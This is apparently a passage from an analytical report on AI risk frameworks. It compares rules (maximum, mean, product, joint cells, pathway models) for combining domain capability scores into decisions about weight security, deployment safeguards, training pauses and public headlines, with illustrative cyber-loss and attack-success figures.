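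We can test the rules for eclipsing and ambiguity using a limit of 3. A limit on the mean would have to be 0.75 or lower to flag the model with scores (0, 3, 0, 0), but above 2 to avoid flagging Q, so no single limit does both. The product of (0, 3, 0, 0) is 0, so no limit above zero would flag that model. The maximum avoids both eclipsing and ambiguity.

The relabelling test matters because the four scores only rank abilities. Renaming 3 as 6 raises P's mean to 2.25, which puts P above Q. Renaming 3 as 20 raises P's product to 20, which also puts P above Q. Neither change affects the ranking by maximum, as long as the designer renumbers all four domains in the same way.

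### Comparing a 2 in cyber with a 2 in biology

That condition is hard to meet because developers' thresholds don't share a unit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to find common minimum thresholds for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and needed three measures: dollars of damage for cyber, casualties for biology, and the rate of AI progress for AI research, which has no single path to harm.

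A California law offers a partial way to compare different harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the first threshold counted only deaths, equating the two would value each death at $20 million, though lawmakers may not have intended that exchange rate. Neither threshold applies to the speed of AI research.

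The harms also differ in how often they happen. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could add about $68 billion a year to cyber losses worldwide, with about 73% of that coming from common crimes such as phishing. Both figures are illustrative because the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves. They give no such estimate for biology because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there is almost no data to calibrate one. A 2 may therefore mean steady losses in cyber but a small chance of mass deaths in biology.

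If the scales don't match, the maximum can rank P and Q the wrong way round. Suppose a panel decides that a step in cyber is half as serious as a step elsewhere. P's highest score drops to 1.5, while Q still has three scores of 2, so Q is now worse.

### Matching the rule to the decision

A developer needs to decide how to protect a model, whom to give access, whether to continue training and what to tell the public. These decisions rarely require knowing which of two models is more dangerous overall. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a workshop of 22 experts. They expected to need several risk models, because one that shows whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguards work best.

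The matching in the next table is an original argument based on the earlier tests, not a proposal from the literature.

| Decision | Rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Strictest requirement from any domain | Strictest level, because of cyber | Strictest level, because of biology |
| Safeguards in use | Separate safeguards for each domain | Strict for cyber, light elsewhere | Moderate in all four |
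| Pausing training | Chance that any domain is past its stopping point | Pause, if 3 is the stopping point | Depends on how likely it is that a 2 is really a 3 |
| Public headline | Maximum, with the driver named | "3, cyber" | "2, all four domains" |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A developer can't protect hacking capabilities separately, because a thief who takes the weights gets every capability. The whole model should therefore have the level of security required for the domain that needs the most protection.

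This doesn't require a 2 to be equally serious in every domain. The designer can first convert each score into the security level it calls for, as in this invented table:

| Score | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If r₁ to r₄ are the four columns, the required security level is max(r₁(s₁), r₂(s₂), r₃(s₃), r₄(s₄)). P needs max(1, 3, 1, 1) = 3 and Q needs max(3, 2, 2, 1) = 3. Level 3 means the same locks and staff checks in every column, so levels from different columns can be compared even though the harms can't. The designer still has to judge how much protection each capability needs.

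One weakness of using the maximum is that a thief who steals Q gets four moderately dangerous capabilities, whose harms may add up. Suppose each step in the score multiplies the possible harm by k, so a score of s stands for a harm of kˢ in any domain. The total is k³ + 3k for P and 4k² for Q. P is worse if k is greater than 3, as the maximum implies, but the two are equal at k = 3, and Q is worse if k is between 1 and 3.

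Published thresholds suggest the steps are large. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". If k is 10, the totals are 1,030 for P and 400 for Q, so ignoring the lower scores makes little difference.

Safeguards on how a model is used are different because a developer can apply them to one domain at a time. For example, it could limit P's advanced hacking abilities to vetted security teams and still let anyone ask about chemistry. The developer should therefore keep the profile and release the model only when the safeguards are adequate in every domain.

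Even within cyber, access controls affect some attackers much more than others. Anterola and colleagues set the exposure from public online access at 1 for every kind of attack and assume that publishing the weights doubles it in every case. They assume that limiting access to trusted customers cuts it to 0.001 for low-skilled criminals but only to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate users. These figures are guesses, but the pattern fits the distinction between weights and access.

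A pause in training affects every domain at once, so the developer needs to know the chance that at least one domain is past its stopping point. Suppose an unnecessary pause does a ninth as much harm as training past a dangerous threshold. By the cost formula that Taggart and Wilke used for floods, the developer should pause if that chance is above 10%. If testers think each of Q's four scores has an 8% chance of really being a 3, no domain justifies a pause by itself. But if the four chances are independent, the chance that at least one score is really a 3 is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. If all four scores are uncertain for the same reason, such as a new training method that nobody knows how to test, that chance could be as low as 8%.

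The maximum is a reasonable choice for the public headline because the overall level is then at least 3 whenever any hazard is rated 3. The headline should also name the hazard that set the level, as OpenAI's announcement about Astra did.

### When two middling scores are worse than one high one

This section has so far treated each domain as having its own path to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability below the level of concern on its own may exceed it when combined with another. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), criticises current frameworks for treating capabilities in isolation.

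For example, hacking skill makes each attack more likely to succeed, while autonomy lets one person launch more attacks. Expected loss is the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. The figures below are invented, and each successful attack costs $1 million.

| Model's abilities | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
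| No AI help | 1,000 | 5% | $50 million |
| Middling skill | 1,000 | 15% | $150 million |
| Middling autonomy | 3,000 | 5% | $150 million |
| High skill | 1,000 | 30% | $300 million |
| Middling skill and middling autonomy | 3,000 | 15% | $450 million |

The maximum would rate high skill alone as worse than the combination, although the combination causes 50% more loss. Anterola and colleagues warn that with full autonomy, the volume of attacks may depend on the AI's abilities rather than on the number of attackers. Some developers already take automation into account. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Anthropic notes in a compliance document that the extent of automation can be an important addition to its threshold criteria for cyber attacks.

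In biology, a combination of capabilities can matter because an attack has to succeed at every stage. If a stage already succeeds 80% of the time, making its success certain raises the attack's overall chance of success by only a quarter. Anterola and colleagues think language models help most with information, while practical laboratory work remains the main barrier. A model that could also direct laboratory robots might lower both barriers, which would make the same knowledge more dangerous.

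AI research affects the other domains differently, because it speeds up their future growth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for AI research, which refers to "accelerating the development of enhanced CBRN weapons and offensive cybersecurity methods". When the AI research score is high, testing more often makes more sense than raising today's cyber score, because raising it would count a danger that doesn't exist yet. If progress is five times as fast as usual, a three-month-old test is as out of date as a 15-month-old one would normally be.

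### Joint cells, automatic rises and pathway models

One way to handle a combination is to write it into a lookup table. The developer adds a score for autonomy and uses this table to adjust the cyber score:

| Cyber score | Autonomy 0 or 1 | Autonomy 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

If Q's autonomy score is 2 instead, its profile is (2, 3, 2, 2). Q then scores at least as high as P in every domain, so no order-preserving rule can rate it below P. The cause is also easy to report, because lowering either cyber or autonomy by one step would bring the adjusted score back to 2.

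The designer has to know which combinations of variables matter. Jackson and colleagues note that five variables have ten pairs and ten variables have 45. Most pairs need no joint cell, but someone has to check them.

An automatic rise avoids that work by raising the overall level when several domains are high, as the hurricane scale does. For example, the level could rise from 2 to 3 when at least two domains score 2. Q would then rise to 3 even if its four capabilities were unrelated. This rule would raise 33 of the 65 possible profiles whose highest score is 2, while a joint cell for cyber and manipulation would raise only nine.

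In practice, the automatic rise would probably apply even more often. Jackson and colleagues write that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so few models are likely to reach 2 in one domain and stay at 0 in the rest. If most models that reach 2 do so in several domains, the rule mainly makes level 3 easier to reach. It would also not cover the combination of cyber and autonomy unless autonomy counted as a domain.

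The most thorough method is to model the whole path from a capability to the harm. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps and ask experts how much a model of a given ability would help at each one. They run simulations that combine these answers with estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. When they applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk in every case. That supports looking at combinations, but the team advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

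The numbers are uncertain. For example, Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance that Mythos Preview could complete a full attack on a company in two ways. In tests on a simulated network, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, or 60%. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, taken mostly from a study of ransomware, gave 8.4%. They estimated $18 billion a year in added losses from such attacks, which the lower figure would reduce to about $2.5 billion.

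Pathway models may still be good enough for filling in a table. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of total damage but rank the same safeguard as most helpful. Similarly, if several models rank middling skill plus autonomy as worse than high skill alone, the designer can raise the alert level for that combination without knowing the loss in dollars. It therefore seems better to use joint cells for a few well-supported combinations, with pathway models as evidence for the entries, than to raise the level automatically.

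Sometimes a developer can test a combination of abilities directly. One simulated attack had 32 steps, and a model needed both skill and persistence to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice and Mythos Preview six times. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that those two models really differ. A test of the whole task measures how the abilities work together, so the developer doesn't have to guess how to combine separate scores.

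### Cost, false alarms, gaming and vague thresholds

Murray and colleagues found that a single detailed risk model could take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. They also tried using AI models in place of experts. This was much faster, but in the cyber study the AI estimates of attack numbers and damage were often well below the human ones. Asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems is also circular.

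The maximum and the profile need no such modelling, because they use only scores the developer already has. A pathway without numbers can still help a developer choose joint cells. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe as steps from a hazard to an event and its consequences. A developer could draw similar maps for each pair of capabilities and build a full model only where two paths meet.

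False alarms become more common as a developer adds domains and joint cells. How much this matters depends on what the alarm triggers. Stronger protection for the weights is useful even if the alarm is false, so one positive test could be enough to justify it. A pause is more disruptive, so the developer might repeat the test first if it can hold the model at its current stage while it waits.

Misses can be the bigger problem when the test is a complete attack. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose completion rate has a confidence interval with a lower end above zero. They intended this to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, but with their method, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.3%. That may be acceptable, since one success proves that the model can complete the attack. Ten failures prove much less, because a model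 that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

A developer could also game the tests. Under the maximum rule, it could lower P to level 2 by choosing a harder cyber test or giving the model less time. Giving it less time would make a real difference, because Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59% better with ten times the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget, the number of attempts and the test software in advance. Independent testers would make cheating harder still, and publishing the profile would let outsiders notice an unexplained drop in a score.

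A developer can leave a domain out of its policy more easily than it can manipulate a test. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did at least as well on the simulated attack but triggered no requirement in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Common minimum thresholds would close that gap if all the main developers adopted them, though Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body could enforce them.

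The hardest objection to answer is that the thresholds are too vague to compare. Jackson and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as an example of wording that identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The problem is worse for loss of control, because *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it, or at what level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A developer can check whether a threshold is specific enough by giving two teams the same evidence and counting how often their scores match.

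Some vague thresholds are compatible when measured the same way. OpenAI's upper threshold for AI research is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is twice the earlier rate for a year. If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold would mean 15 months of normal progress in three months, and Anthropic's 24 months in 12. Anterola and colleagues show that both amount to an extra year of progress, assuming the two starting rates are equal. Working out how much of the acceleration came from AI would still be difficult.

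When evaluators can't agree on a score, they can report a range. Under an order-preserving rule, combining the lowest scores gives the lowest possible level, and combining the highest scores gives the highest. If Q's cyber score could be 2 or 3, its overall level under the maximum rule is also 2 or 3. The developer can publish both levels in the headline and use the higher one to decide how to protect the weights, because the effects of an underestimate there could be impossible to reverse.
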